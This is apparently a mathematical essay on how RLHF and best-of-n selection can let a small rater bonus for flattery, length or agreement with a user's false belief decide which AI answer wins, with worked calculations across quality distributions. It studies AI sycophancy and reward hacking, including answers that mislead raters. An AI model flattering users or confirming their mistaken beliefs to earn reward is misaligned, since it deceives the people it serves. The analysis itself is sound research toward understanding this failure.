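# How strong selection on ratings lets small persuasive or flattering features decide which AI answer wins

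## How answers are scored and selected, and the argument in outline

Companies that build AI assistants rarely have a formula for a good answer. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether advice about a difficult job offer is sound or an explanation suits the person who asked for it. When no program can check the answer, developers commonly have people compare answers, train a second model to predict which answer those people would choose, and treat its predictions as a score to maximize. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. By 2026, developers use RLHF alongside training on tasks with automatic checks. AI judges supply many of the comparisons that people once made, though the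 leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

Raters may choose a flattering or confident answer slightly more often than a plain one of the same quality. This advantage can look harmless in a single comparison, but according to one argument about RLHF, it can decide which answer wins when developers select strongly for high scores, because the top-scoring answers may be nearly equal in quality. Whether the argument holds depends on how answers are scored and how developers use the scores.

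### From comparisons to a score

In the basic task, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and some early work used an eight-point scale with no tie. According to Lambert, developers usually reduce the rating to a winner and a loser before training. Raters sometimes rank several answers at once. Developers then often break the ranking into pairs, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes, so a ranking of four answers yields six comparisons.

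The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns such records into numbers. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Answer A has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal, about 73% when it leads by one unit, and about 88% when it leads by two. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another score. The formula is simpler when written as the odds that A wins, which are exp(r_A − r_B).

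A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. During training, it scores both answers in a pair, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two units higher, and 2.13 if it scores two units lower. Training makes thousands of small adjustments to lower the average penalty. The resulting model can score answers that no person has read, which makes large-scale selection practical.

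The score is a proxy for true quality, which means how good an answer is by the standard the designers care about. The two can differ when a rater cannot see a fault. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes this as a gap between what is correct and what looks correct to people. A re-analysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, disputes the paper's experiments, partly because in one of them the reward model had to judge answers about a story without the story's text. The distinction between being correct and looking correct holds even if those experiments are flawed.

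### Two ways of using the score

The simpler use is best-of-n, in which the system draws n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model. Lambert reports that related techniques often run in the expensive tiers of chat products. Rejection sampling is similar to best-of-n but also trains the language model on the highest-scoring answers, typically after drawing 10 to 30 or more per prompt.

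Reinforcement learning changes the model through a loop described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated answers less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect the result. Treating the reward as a single score is therefore a simplification, but a fair one once the weights are set.

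Reinforcement learning without a brake can go badly wrong. Lambert mentions models that repeat themselves, switch languages or produce readable mathematical reasoning with wildly incorrect answers. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when the trained model favors answers that the starting model would seldom write. The ideal solution to this trade-off has a short formula:

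new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call β the tilt strength. It is the reciprocal of the penalty's weight, so a weaker penalty means a larger tilt. Other writers use β for the penalty's weight itself. Real training only approximates the formula.

Both n and β measure selection strength. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave the winner unchanged, whereas in the tilted model it would have the same effect as doubling β.

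### What a small advantage is worth

Here, a feature is a property of an answer that can change its score without improving its true quality. The usual examples are flattery, a persuasive tone and length. A feature's bonus is the amount it adds to the score. Its per-comparison effect is how much it changes the answer's chance of winning one pairwise judgment.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the effect into the bonus. Suppose raters see many pairs of equally good answers, one flattering and one plain, and choose the flattering one 55% of the time. The odds are 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and the bonus is the natural logarithm of the odds:

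ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same conversion for a shift from 50% to 53% and get 0.12. They use hypothetical numbers to illustrate a hypothesis about tired or distressed raters, but the arithmetic applies to any such shift. It assumes that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, whereas a real reward model is trained on many pairs at once and leaves some error.

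Published effects come in several units, so we convert them to bonuses to compare them. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from a French chatbot arena, a site where visitors choose between two answers, and found that greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning. That corresponds to a win rate of about 52% in an otherwise even contest, or a bonus of 0.08 if the whole association were causal, which the study does not show. Leaderboards use rating points. On the scale in *RSI Arena* (2026), a 100-point lead means an expected 64% of the votes, so a bonus of 0.20 is about 35 points.

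The conversion assumes that the two answers are otherwise equally good. If one answer would already win 80% of the time, a bonus of 0.20 raises that only to 83%. Treating an average effect over many lopsided pairs as a departure from 50% therefore understates the bonus.

Raters choosing between two equally good answers pick the flattering one 55% of the time and the plain one 45% of the time. A reward model that has learned a bonus of 0.20 for flattery, and scores the two answers alike in every other respect, always ranks the flattering one higher, because its scores are fixed while raters' choices vary. Best-of-n then always picks the flattering answer over the plain one. When the leading candidates differ in other ways too, the effect of the bonus depends on how large 0.20 is compared with those other differences in score.

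### The argument, step by step

1. Selection concentrates on the highest scores. For best-of-n this is a matter of mathematics. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, derive the winner's exact distribution from a simple fact: all n draws land in the bottom fraction q of the model's score distribution with probability q to the power n. With 100 draws, the winner comes from outside the top 5% only about 0.6% of the time (0.95 to the power 100). For reinforcement learning the tilt formula plays the same part, with the reservation that real training may fall short of it.

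2. True-quality differences are small among those top answers. Mathematics can show when this holds for an assumed spread of quality, but only measurement can show what the spread is. The test needs a standard independent of the score, such as checkable answers or expert judges. The premise is plausible for a request to polish a cover letter. It fails for a hard proof if one candidate in the pool is right and the others are wrong.

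3. A feature adds a modest bonus. Preference records, scores from reward models and experiments that alter only the feature all bear on this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published findings that length and agreement with the user's beliefs both earn reward. Experiments count for more than correlations, since a longer answer may also be a better one. Nor does the bonus always point the same way. When Shapira and colleagues scored agreeing and correcting answers to users who held a false belief, agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On most of the others, correction did.

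4. So the feature often decides the winner. It decides the winner if a different answer would have won with the bonus removed and everything else unchanged. A researcher can check this directly by rescoring the same pool without the bonus. The inference also needs more than near-equality in true quality, because reward models make errors unrelated to the feature. Two answers of identical quality may differ by a whole unit of score through such errors, and a bonus of 0.20 will seldom reverse a gap of that size.

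5. So selected outputs fill up with the feature. The evidence here comes from experiments that raise n or β and count how often the feature appears among the outputs. The right comparison is with its share before selection: if half the pool flatters, half the winners would flatter even without a bonus. The pool must also contain some variety. Best-of-n cannot select flattery that the model never writes, and it cannot increase a share that is already 100%. Shapira and colleagues found that a larger n raised the rate of agreement with false beliefs on prompts where agreement scored higher on average, and lowered it where correction did.

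The argument's weak points are the claim that answers differ little in true quality and the inference that a small bonus for persuasive or flattering features therefore decides which answer wins. Both depend on how large the bonus is relative to the spread of everything else in the score among the top answers. An effect measured per comparison gives only the size of the bonus.

### Deciding the winner and lowering true quality

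Even if every step of the argument is true, it does not show that answers get worse. For example, ten answers might be equally correct and useful, with five of them opening with a compliment. If compliments earn no bonus, small random differences in scoring pick the winner. With a bonus larger than those differences, one of the five always wins. The compliment then decides which answers can win, but the user gets advice exactly as good as before.

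When candidates do differ in quality, the loss in quality from choosing the highest-scoring answer is limited in the simplest case. Suppose an answer's score is exactly its true quality Q, measured in score units, plus a bonus b if it has the feature. Let W be the selected answer and T the answer of highest true quality. W scored at least as high as T, and the bonus added at most b to W's score, so Q_W is at least Q_T − b. If b is 0.20, the loss is at most 0.20 units, a difference in quality that raters would detect only 55% of the time. This limit does not depend on the number of candidates n, so a larger n can make the feature nearly universal among winners without increasing the maximum loss.

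The limit holds only if the score has no other faults. Suppose the flattering answer also confirms a user's mistaken belief about a medicine, and the rater does not notice. The score then leaves out the harm, and the loss can be as large as the harm itself, even if the preference data showed only a small bonus for flattery. An answer's true quality can also fall short of its score without any identifiable feature causing the gap. This can happen through chance error in the scores (regressional Goodhart) or because hard optimization reaches unusual answers that the reward model scores wrongly (extremal Goodhart).

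The two claims therefore need different evidence. Counting compliments in the winning answers can show that this feature is spreading, but showing that true quality has fallen requires a separate measure of quality and a stated baseline. The baseline matters because a winner may be slightly worse than the best answer in its pool and still far better than one drawn from the pool at random.

Judging answers one at a time can also miss harm that appears only across many answers. One compliment on a draft essay may do no harm. But if selection produces an assistant that compliments every draft, its praise no longer helps a writer tell a good draft from a bad one, even though each reply, judged alone, would get the same mark for quality as before.

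## Calculations for best-of-n: how close the top candidates are and what a small bonus does

Best-of-n is simple enough that we can use arithmetic to test one premise of the argument, that the top-scoring answers differ little in true quality. The calculation requires assumptions about how quality varies across the answers a model would write to a prompt and about how those answers are scored. The simplest scoring rule is that a score equals true quality plus the bonus for the feature. Real scores also contain noise, and its effect on the winners' quality requires a separate theory.

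### Where the winner comes from

Take all the answers a model might write to one prompt, and label each with the fraction u of answers that score lower. An answer at u = 0.99 is at the 99th percentile. As noted earlier, the winner falls below u with probability u to the power n. Differentiating gives the probability density of the winner's position:

n × u^(n−1)

A single random draw has a density of 1 at every u, so the formula also gives the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the chance of returning an answer at each level. With n = 64, this factor is 64 at the very top, 34 at the 99th percentile, 2.5 at the 95th, and 0.08 at the 90th.

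The winner therefore lies above the 99th percentile with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, round this to half and point out that the usual tests of reward models average over answers that best-of-n would almost never select. By their bound, a fault confined to the top 1% of scores can change the winners' average quality by at most 4% of the full range of quality at n = 4 and at most 47% at n = 64. A developer who checks a reward model only at small n could miss such a fault.

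The winner's average position is n/(n+1), or 98.5% at n = 64 and 99.0% at n = 100. Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-n winner outscores a fresh draw from the model at most this fraction of the time. Measured by rank, nearly all the benefit of selection therefore comes from the early draws, and later draws only move the winner within the top few percent.

The same weighting can be used in training. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) derive a method for training models whose users will later apply best-of-n. In the reinforcement learning version, they multiply each answer's update by n × F^(n − 1), where F is the share of answers that score lower, so the highest-ranked answers supply almost all of the training signal.

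The density formula assumes that the model rarely writes the same answer twice. If a model has only two equally likely answers, best-of-n picks the better one with probability 1 − 0.5^n, so drawing more than ten times adds almost nothing. Beirami and colleagues find that with L equally likely answers, best-of-n stops moving away from the starting model at around n = L. For a short factual question, a hundred draws may contain only five distinct answers, and drawing more doesn't change the gap between the best two.

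### How far apart the leading candidates are

Ranks alone don't show how much quality separates the candidates. The answers at the 98th and 99th percentiles could be practically identical or very different, depending on how quality is distributed.

The argument that small features can decide the winner is strongest when quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In that case, n candidates divide the interval into n + 1 pieces with an average length of 1/(n+1). The expected gap between the best candidate and the runner-up is also 1/(n+1), which is 0.091 at n = 10 and 0.0099 at n = 100.

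For other distributions, we can find the expected gap between the top two candidates by considering what happens if we discard one of the n candidates at random. With probability 1/n we remove the best one, and the best quality in the pool drops by the gap to the runner-up. Otherwise the best quality stays the same. The nth draw therefore raises the expected best quality by the expected gap divided by n, so the expected gap equals n times the gain from the last draw. This means the top candidates get closer together as n grows only if the gain from each extra draw shrinks faster than 1/n.

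For normally distributed quality, the best of 10 candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the runner-up is 1.00 above, a gap of 0.54. With 100 candidates, the averages are 2.51 and 2.15, a gap of 0.36. With 1,000, the gap is 0.29. Increasing n from 10 to 1,000 therefore shrinks the gap by slightly less than half.

The exponential distribution has a longer upper tail, and with it the average gap between first and second place does not shrink at all as n grows. This follows from a result by Alfréd Rényi, which Boucheron and Thomas (2012) use in *Concentration inequalities for order statistics* to bound how much the ranked values of a sample vary. If n light bulbs have exponential lifetimes with a mean of one year, a bulb that has burned for five years has the same remaining life, on average, as a new one. When only one bulb is left burning, it will therefore last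 another year on average, whether there were ten bulbs at the start or ten thousand. That extra year is the gap between first and second place. The gap between second and third place averages half a year, because either of two bulbs could fail next, and the gap between third and fourth averages a third of a year.

Boucheron and Thomas extend this to other distributions using the hazard rate, which is the density at a given level divided by the share of the distribution above that level. For the bulbs, it is the failure rate among those still burning. The gap between the top two candidates is roughly one divided by the hazard rate near the top. The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate, so its gap is constant too. The normal distribution's hazard rate rises slowly with the level, so its gaps slowly shrink. In heavy-tailed distributions, the hazard rate falls and the gaps grow.

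A Pareto distribution is a standard heavy-tailed example. With an exponent of 3, the share of candidates above a level x falls as 1/x³. The expected gap is then exactly one third of the expected best value, and both grow as the cube root of n.

Expected gap between the best two candidates, in standard deviations of quality:

| Distribution of quality | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
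| Uniform | 0.31 | 0.034 | 0.0035 |
| Normal | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Exponential | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

Strong selection alone does not guarantee that the top candidates are nearly equal in quality. Drawing more candidates quickly narrows the gap between the best ones if quality has a hard upper limit and many answers fall near it. Without such a limit, the gap may shrink very slowly, stay the same or grow.

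### Bunched leaders and pools near a ceiling

"Small differences in quality" can describe two situations. The answers in a pool may vary widely while the best few are close together, as in a large pool where quality is uniformly distributed. Or all the answers may be near the maximum quality, and so about equally good. For example, a request to correct the commas in a paragraph might produce a hundred answers that no expert could rank.

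When the candidates' quality is near a ceiling, the feature can decide which answer wins with very little selection. Suppose half the answers have the feature and its bonus is much larger than any difference in quality. Any answer with the feature then outscores any answer without it, so an answer without it wins only if no candidate has it. That happens 25% of the time at n = 2 and 0.1% of the time at n = 10. A 55% preference among raters is enough to produce this effect, because the reward model's scores are consistent even though raters' choices vary.

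Tasks with right and wrong answers can produce widely spread scores with exact ties at the top. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, the scores reliably separate right from wrong, and the bonus is too small to lift a wrong answer above a right one. A pool of 100 draws then has about ten correct answers. If half of all answers, right or wrong, carry the feature, the chance that no correct answer carries it is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the feature appears in 99.4% of winners. The bonus doesn't make the winner less likely to be correct, since it only breaks ties among correct answers. If only one answer in 10,000 is correct, a pool of 100 will rarely contain one, but when it does, that answer wins with or without the feature.

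### One small bonus in four pools

The effect of a bonus is easiest to see when the per-comparison effect is fixed and only the distribution of quality changes. Suppose half the candidates have a feature unrelated to their quality, and raters give that feature a bonus just large enough that a random candidate with it outscores a random candidate without it 54.9% of the time.

In the earlier 55% example, the two answers were equally good. Here they differ in quality, so a plain candidate wins whenever it is better by more than the bonus. With uniform quality on 0 to 1 and a bonus of 0.05, that happens with probability 0.95²/2, or 45.1%, so the candidate with the feature wins 54.9% of the time. The same rate requires a bonus of about 0.17 for normal quality with a standard deviation of 1, about 0.10 for exponential quality with a mean of 1, and about 0.04 for the Pareto distribution with a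 minimum of 1. The earlier bonus of 0.20 score units would match the normal case if the pool's quality had a standard deviation of about 1.15 units.

Now look only at candidates whose score is close to some value s. Those without the feature have quality s. Those with it have quality s − b, because the bonus b supplied the rest. If f is the density of quality, the odds that such a candidate carries the feature are

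f(s − b) / f(s)

Best-of-n selects candidates with high s, so the share of winners with the feature depends on this ratio at the top of the pool.

**Uniform quality.** Plain candidates can score at most 1, but candidates with the feature can reach 1.05, and 2.5% of the pool scores above 1. If any of the n candidates scores above 1, the winner has the feature. Otherwise the two groups are equally likely to win, apart from a negligible correction at small n. The winner therefore has the feature with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.975^n, which is 61% at n = 10 and 96% at n = 100.

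When quality is normally distributed, the odds at score s are exp(bs − b²/2), so they rise with the winning score. At n = 100, a typical winning score is about 2.6, which gives odds of about 1.55 to 1 and a share of 61%.

If quality is exponentially distributed, the odds that an answer has the feature are exp(b), about 1.11 to 1, at every score above b. Answers with the feature make up 52.6% of winners at n = 10 and at any larger n.

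If quality follows a Pareto distribution, the density far out in its heavy tail barely changes over a distance as short as the bonus b. As selection gets stronger, the odds that the winning answer has the feature therefore approach 1 to 1, and the feature matters less.

Share of winners with the feature:

| Distribution of quality | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
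| Uniform | 50% | 52% | 61% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Normal | 50% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 64% |
| Exponential | 50% | 52% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 50% | 52% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

At n = 2 the four pools give exactly the same result, because choosing between two candidates takes one comparison and the feature has the same effect per comparison in every pool. At larger n, the result also depends on the shape of the quality distribution. A researcher who knows only that a feature moves single judgments from 50% to 55% therefore can't tell whether it will appear in half of the winners at n = 1,000 or in nearly all of them.

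The table also shows how often the feature decides the winner, meaning that a different answer would have won without the bonus. This happens only when the best candidate lacks the feature and a slightly worse one with it overtakes. If the best candidate has the feature, it gets the same bonus as any rival with the feature and still wins. Each contest the bonus decides adds one winner with the feature, so the share of contests decided is the share of winners with the feature minus the 50% expected without the bonus. At n = 100, that is 46% of contests for uniform quality, 11% for normal quality and 3% for exponential quality, so it is fair to say the feature "often decides the winner" only when quality is uniform.

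The effect of a bonus depends on its size relative to the expected gap between the top two candidates. As a rule of thumb, the odds in the feature's favor are roughly exp(bonus ÷ expected gap). This is exact for exponentially distributed quality. For normally distributed quality at n = 100, it gives a probability of 62%, close to the true 61%, but its estimate is too high for uniformly distributed quality.

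### When the feature changes the spread of scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Its theorem applies equally well to answers with and without a feature. If both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the group with the higher average wins a share of contests that approaches 100% as n goes to infinity, however small its advantage. But with the bonus used here, the feature's share of winners would reach 90% only at around 10^36 draws.

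The theorem also covers groups with different spreads, and there the wider group wins in the limit even if its average is lower. Pairwise tests, the usual way of measuring a feature's effect, can miss this. For example, flattery might leave the average score unchanged but make scores more variable, because it sometimes delights raters and sometimes annoys them. If the standard deviation were 1.1 for flattering answers and 1.0 for plain ones, the win rate in a pairwise test would be exactly 50%. At n = 100, flattering answers would still supply about 63% of the winners, slightly more than with the bonus of 0.17.

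So pairwise win rates can suggest that a feature will dominate the selected answers even if exponentially distributed scores would prevent that, and they can fail to reveal a feature that matters only among the highest scores.

### What is known about real pools

True quality on open-ended requests is hard to chart. Researchers have charted the scores themselves, which contain both quality and the reward model's errors.

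Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers per problem with six reward models. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, answered grade-school mathematics problems, five of the six reward models gave correct answers scores that bunched near the top, with a long lower tail. When the weaker Pythia-12B answered harder competition problems, the scores of correct answers were close to symmetric. Easy tasks may push scores toward a ceiling, although both the model and the problems changed between the two cases. For one reward model, a normal curve passed a standard test of fit for the correct Pythia answers 47% of the time, compared with 81% for a more flexible skewed curve. A normal distribution is therefore a reasonable first guess for the pool of scores, but it often needs correcting.

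Score units also differ between reward models. Across the models and datasets that Yano and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of scores among correct answers ranged from about 0.6 to 7.3. A bonus of 0.20 would be about a third of the smallest spread and less than 3% of the largest. Comparing bonuses across reward models therefore requires knowing the spread of scores as well as the size of the bonus.

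The shape of the score distribution also varies between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sampled 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts from a collection of open-ended instructions, and estimated how densely each prompt's scores crowd toward the maximum possible score. Some prompts had many answers near the maximum and others had almost none. (The paper calls the crowded case "heavy-tailed", whereas in the Pareto example a heavy tail means a few answers far above the rest.) If the distribution of true quality varies as much as the distribution of these scores, the same bonus could decide most contests on one prompt and hardly any on another. An average over prompts would hide that difference.

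### The limit on lost quality

Even where a feature takes over completely, the harm it does may be slight. The earlier proof for one bonus extends to any number of features. Let B be the total that features add to or subtract from an answer's score. Let W be the winner and T the candidate with the highest true quality. Because W scored at least as high as T,

Q_W + B_W ≥ Q_T + B_T, and therefore Q_T − Q_W ≤ B_W − B_T

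With a single bonus b, the right-hand side reaches its maximum of b only if the winner has the feature and the best candidate lacks it. The limit holds for any distribution of quality and any frequency of the feature.

The average loss is usually far below that limit. In the uniform example, where the limit is 0.05, the winner is on average 0.003 worse than the best candidate at n = 10 and 0.007 worse at n = 100. At n = 1,000 the average loss falls to 0.001, although practically every winner has the feature, because the pool then contains about 500 candidates with the feature and the best of those is almost as good as the best overall. Selection still raises quality far above 0.5, the average for a random draw.

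In the normal example at n = 100, the bonus changes the winner in 11% of contests, and in those contests the loss is about half the size of the bonus. Averaged over all contests, the loss is about 0.01 standard deviations.

These figures show that flattery can become widespread without making the answers much worse. When many of the top candidates are nearly equal in quality, a small bonus for flattery can often change which one wins, but the winner is only slightly worse than the answer it replaced.

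### Harmful features, many features and repeated rounds

The bound assumes that the feature itself does no harm. If it lowers true quality by h and raters don't notice, as in the earlier example of the mistaken belief about a medicine, its effective bonus relative to true quality and the limit on the loss both rise to b + h.

Harm of this kind can also make stronger selection lower the winner's average true quality. If the feature lowers true quality by 0.5 in the uniform pool with its bonus of 0.05, a random draw has an average true quality of 0.25. Best-of-n raises this to 0.60 at n = 10 and to a peak of 0.61 near n = 14. Beyond that, the winner becomes more likely to have the feature, and this loss outweighs the improvement in the rest of the answer, so the average falls to 0.50 at n = 100. That is still twice the average for a random draw, but the 100 candidates usually include one without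 the feature whose true quality is about 0.98.

A theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) is too strong as stated. It holds that as n grows, average true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, which would let a developer find the best n by stopping at the first decline. In the harmful-feature pool, however, the average peaks, falls to 0.49 near n = 200, and then rises slowly toward 0.50, which makes two turns. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which the curve of average quality turns no more often than true quality does when plotted against score rank. Stopping at the first decline is therefore safe only if that plot has a single peak. It would happen to work in this pool, because the average never returns to its earlier peak.

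A second reply is that real answers have many features. Flattery, length, confident wording, headings and agreement with the user might each earn a small bonus, and the bound on lost quality is then the sum of all the bonuses. Suppose the normal pool at n = 100 has 20 independent features, each present in half the answers and worth 0.17 standard deviations. The total bonus is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.39, and is hard to distinguish from noise in the score. The average winner has about 12 of the 20 features, compared with 10 for a random answer, so no single feature stands out as alarming. But the average loss in true quality is about 0.17 standard deviations, nearly twenty times the loss from one feature. The bound, 3.5 standard deviations, is too loose to be reassuring.

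The third reply is that repeated selection compounds the effect. The bound compares a winner with the other candidates in its own pool, but rejection sampling trains the model on the winners and then draws a new pool from the changed model. Suppose that training reproduces the winners' mix of features exactly and that each new pool has the same distribution of quality as the first. With uniform quality and n = 10, the feature's share rises from 50% to 61% after one round, 72% after two and 92% after five. The shift also becomes large in the exponential pool, where each round multiplies the odds by 1.11. The share there reaches 74% after ten rounds and 89% after twenty.

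Repeated rounds of selection and training can also strengthen the feature. If mild praise gets a bonus of b, lavish praise might get 2b. A model that seldom wrote lavish praise may write it more often after training on answers full of mild praise, and the next round can then select it. The difference in bonuses between the candidates in a pool still limits the loss within that pool, but there is no such limit across rounds, because the plain answers that would have made the fairest comparison may have disappeared.

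## Calculations for reinforcement learning: how a small bonus grows during training

In best-of-n, a bonus changes the result only if two candidates in the same pool are close enough for it to reverse their order. Reinforcement learning instead changes the probability of every possible answer, so a small bonus can have a large effect even when answers differ widely in quality.

### The ideal policy and the odds formula

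Training with a KL penalty aims to maximize the average score minus the KL divergence divided by the tilt strength β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof that the exponential formula given earlier is the solution. Let Z be the average of exp(β × score) over the starting model's answers. For any policy, meaning any assignment of probabilities to answers,

average score − KL(policy, starting model)/β = ln(Z)/β − KL(policy, ideal policy)/β

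The term ln(Z)/β is the same for every policy. The last KL divergence is zero if the policy matches the ideal one and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had the formula by 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Now suppose that an answer's score is its quality Q plus a bonus b if it has the feature, and that in the starting model's answers the feature is independent of quality. An answer with the feature gets the weight exp(βQ) × exp(βb), and an answer without it gets exp(βQ). The average of exp(βQ) is the same in both groups, so it cancels when we divide one group's total weight by the other's:

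new odds of the feature = old odds × exp(β × b)

For the bonus of 0.20, which corresponds to a 55% preference between equally good answers, the formula gives:

| Tilt strength β | Odds multiplied by | Share starting at 50% | Share starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 88% | 7% |
| 20 | 55 | 98% | 36% |

At a given tilt, these figures hold for any distribution of quality, so amplification here does not require the argument's second premise, that the top answers are nearly equal in quality. In a best-of-n pool, a plain answer can win because the pool happens to contain no flattering answer of similar quality. But the ideal policy covers all the answers the model could write, and at every level of quality it shifts probability from the plain versions to the flattering ones.

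This shift does not lower true quality if the feature is harmless. Quality and the feature enter the formula separately, so at a fixed tilt the trained model's answers have the same distribution of quality with or without the bonus. If the feature does harm that is not reflected in the score, the average loss is the harm multiplied by the rise in the feature's share. For a feature that began in half the answers, the average loss at a tilt of 10 is 38% of the harm.

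The result depends on assuming that flattery is independent of quality, and this assumption matters most at the top of the quality range. A strong tilt puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. If the best answers are all plain, their advantage in quality can outweigh the bonus, however common flattery is among mediocre answers.

### The same distance in different pools

KL divergence puts a tilt of 10 and a pool of 100 on the same scale. For best-of-n, the density n × u^(n−1) gives a divergence of ln n − (n−1)/n, or 3.6 at n = 100. For three of the earlier pools, with the same bonuses, the next table lists the tilt that gives the ideal policy the same divergence.

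| Distribution of quality | Bonus | Tilt needed | Feature's share, ideal policy | Feature's share, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05 | 61 | 95% | 96% |
| Normal | 0.17 | 2.7 | 61% | 61% |
| Exponential | 0.10 | 0.85 | 52% | 53% |

The two methods agree closely, so the distribution of quality still matters, though less directly. In the uniform pool, quality soon approaches its ceiling, and the tilt can be large without moving the policy far from the starting model. In the exponential pool, most of the movement is toward rare answers of very high quality, and the average Z becomes infinite at a tilt of 1. In the Pareto pool, Z is infinite at any positive tilt. Real models write answers of limited length with finite scores, so an ideal policy always exists for them, but in a heavy-tailed pool it concentrates on a few extreme answers.

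If a developer holds the tilt fixed, near-equality in quality doesn't affect how much training amplifies a small bonus. If the developer instead stops training at a fixed KL divergence, training amplifies the bonus much more on prompts where quality has a ceiling.

### When the feature and quality are related

Flattering answers may be better or worse than plain ones on average, and the odds formula then fails. Shapira and colleagues prove a general result for any measurable behavior g, such as whether an answer agrees with a user's false belief:

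change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(β × score)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive if answers that show the behavior tend to have larger exponential weights. For a yes-or-no behavior that the starting model shows with probability p, the formula becomes

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × score) among answers with the behavior, and m₀ is the same average among answers without it. In the earlier example with a tilt of 10, m₁ is 7.4 times m₀, and the formula gives the same rise of 38 percentage points.

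The factor p × (1 − p) is zero if the starting model always or never shows the behavior. If the model always corrects users' false beliefs, for example, training has no agreeing answers to amplify, even if the reward model would have scored them highly.

At a small tilt, the change is approximately β × p × (1 − p) × the gap in mean score between the two groups. For a bonus of 0.20 and a feature in half the answers, this predicts a rise of 5 points at a tilt of 1, which is almost exactly right. At a tilt of 10 it predicts 50 points, which is too high because growth slows as the feature takes over. A lemma in the same paper shows that the growth rate at any tilt equals the covariance between behavior and score under the policy at that tilt. For an independent feature with bonus b, this is b × p × (1 − p), so the feature's share follows an S-shaped curve as the tilt increases. With the same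 bonus, the share grows by about 5 points per unit of tilt at 50%, but by only 0.2 points at 1%. A rare feature can therefore look stable early in training and spread quickly later.

When the tilt is strong, the gap in mean scores can also be a misleading guide to which answers gain share. In a counterexample adapted from Shapira and colleagues, half of a model's answers agree with a mistaken user, and all of these score 1. Of the correcting answers, 99% score 0 and 1% are outstanding and score 5. Agreeing answers have a much higher mean score (1 versus 0.05), and their share rises to 60% at a tilt of 0.5. It then falls to 52% at a tilt of 1 and 3% at a tilt of 2, because exponential weights favor the few outstanding corrections. If the rare, very high scores belong to agreeing answers instead, a strong tilt can increase agreement even when its mean score is lower.

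Best-of-n has a matching theorem:

change in the average of g = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

U is the answer's score quantile, the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Apart from ties, the formula with U describes best-of-n exactly, while the exponential formula describes only the goal of reinforcement learning. Because U depends only on rank, an outstanding answer gains nothing from a wide margin. The reversal still occurs in the example because the outstanding corrections rank first. Agreeing answers make up about three quarters of winners at n = 2, 95% at n = 10 and under 1% at n = 1,000.

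### From human comparisons to the learned reward

These theorems take the scores as given. To find where a gap in mean score comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, because only these pairs compare the two groups directly. They take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in each mixed pair, then average over all such pairs. If a Bradley-Terry model can fit the raters' choices exactly and has unlimited data, this average equals the gap in mean score. A 55% preference for agreement in every mixed pair then gives a gap of 0.20.

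The gap can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of beating any correction, while the other 10% give such dangerous advice that their chance is only 1%. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary agreeing answers and −4.6 for the dangerous ones, so the average gap is −0.09. A very weak tilt therefore makes agreement slightly rarer.

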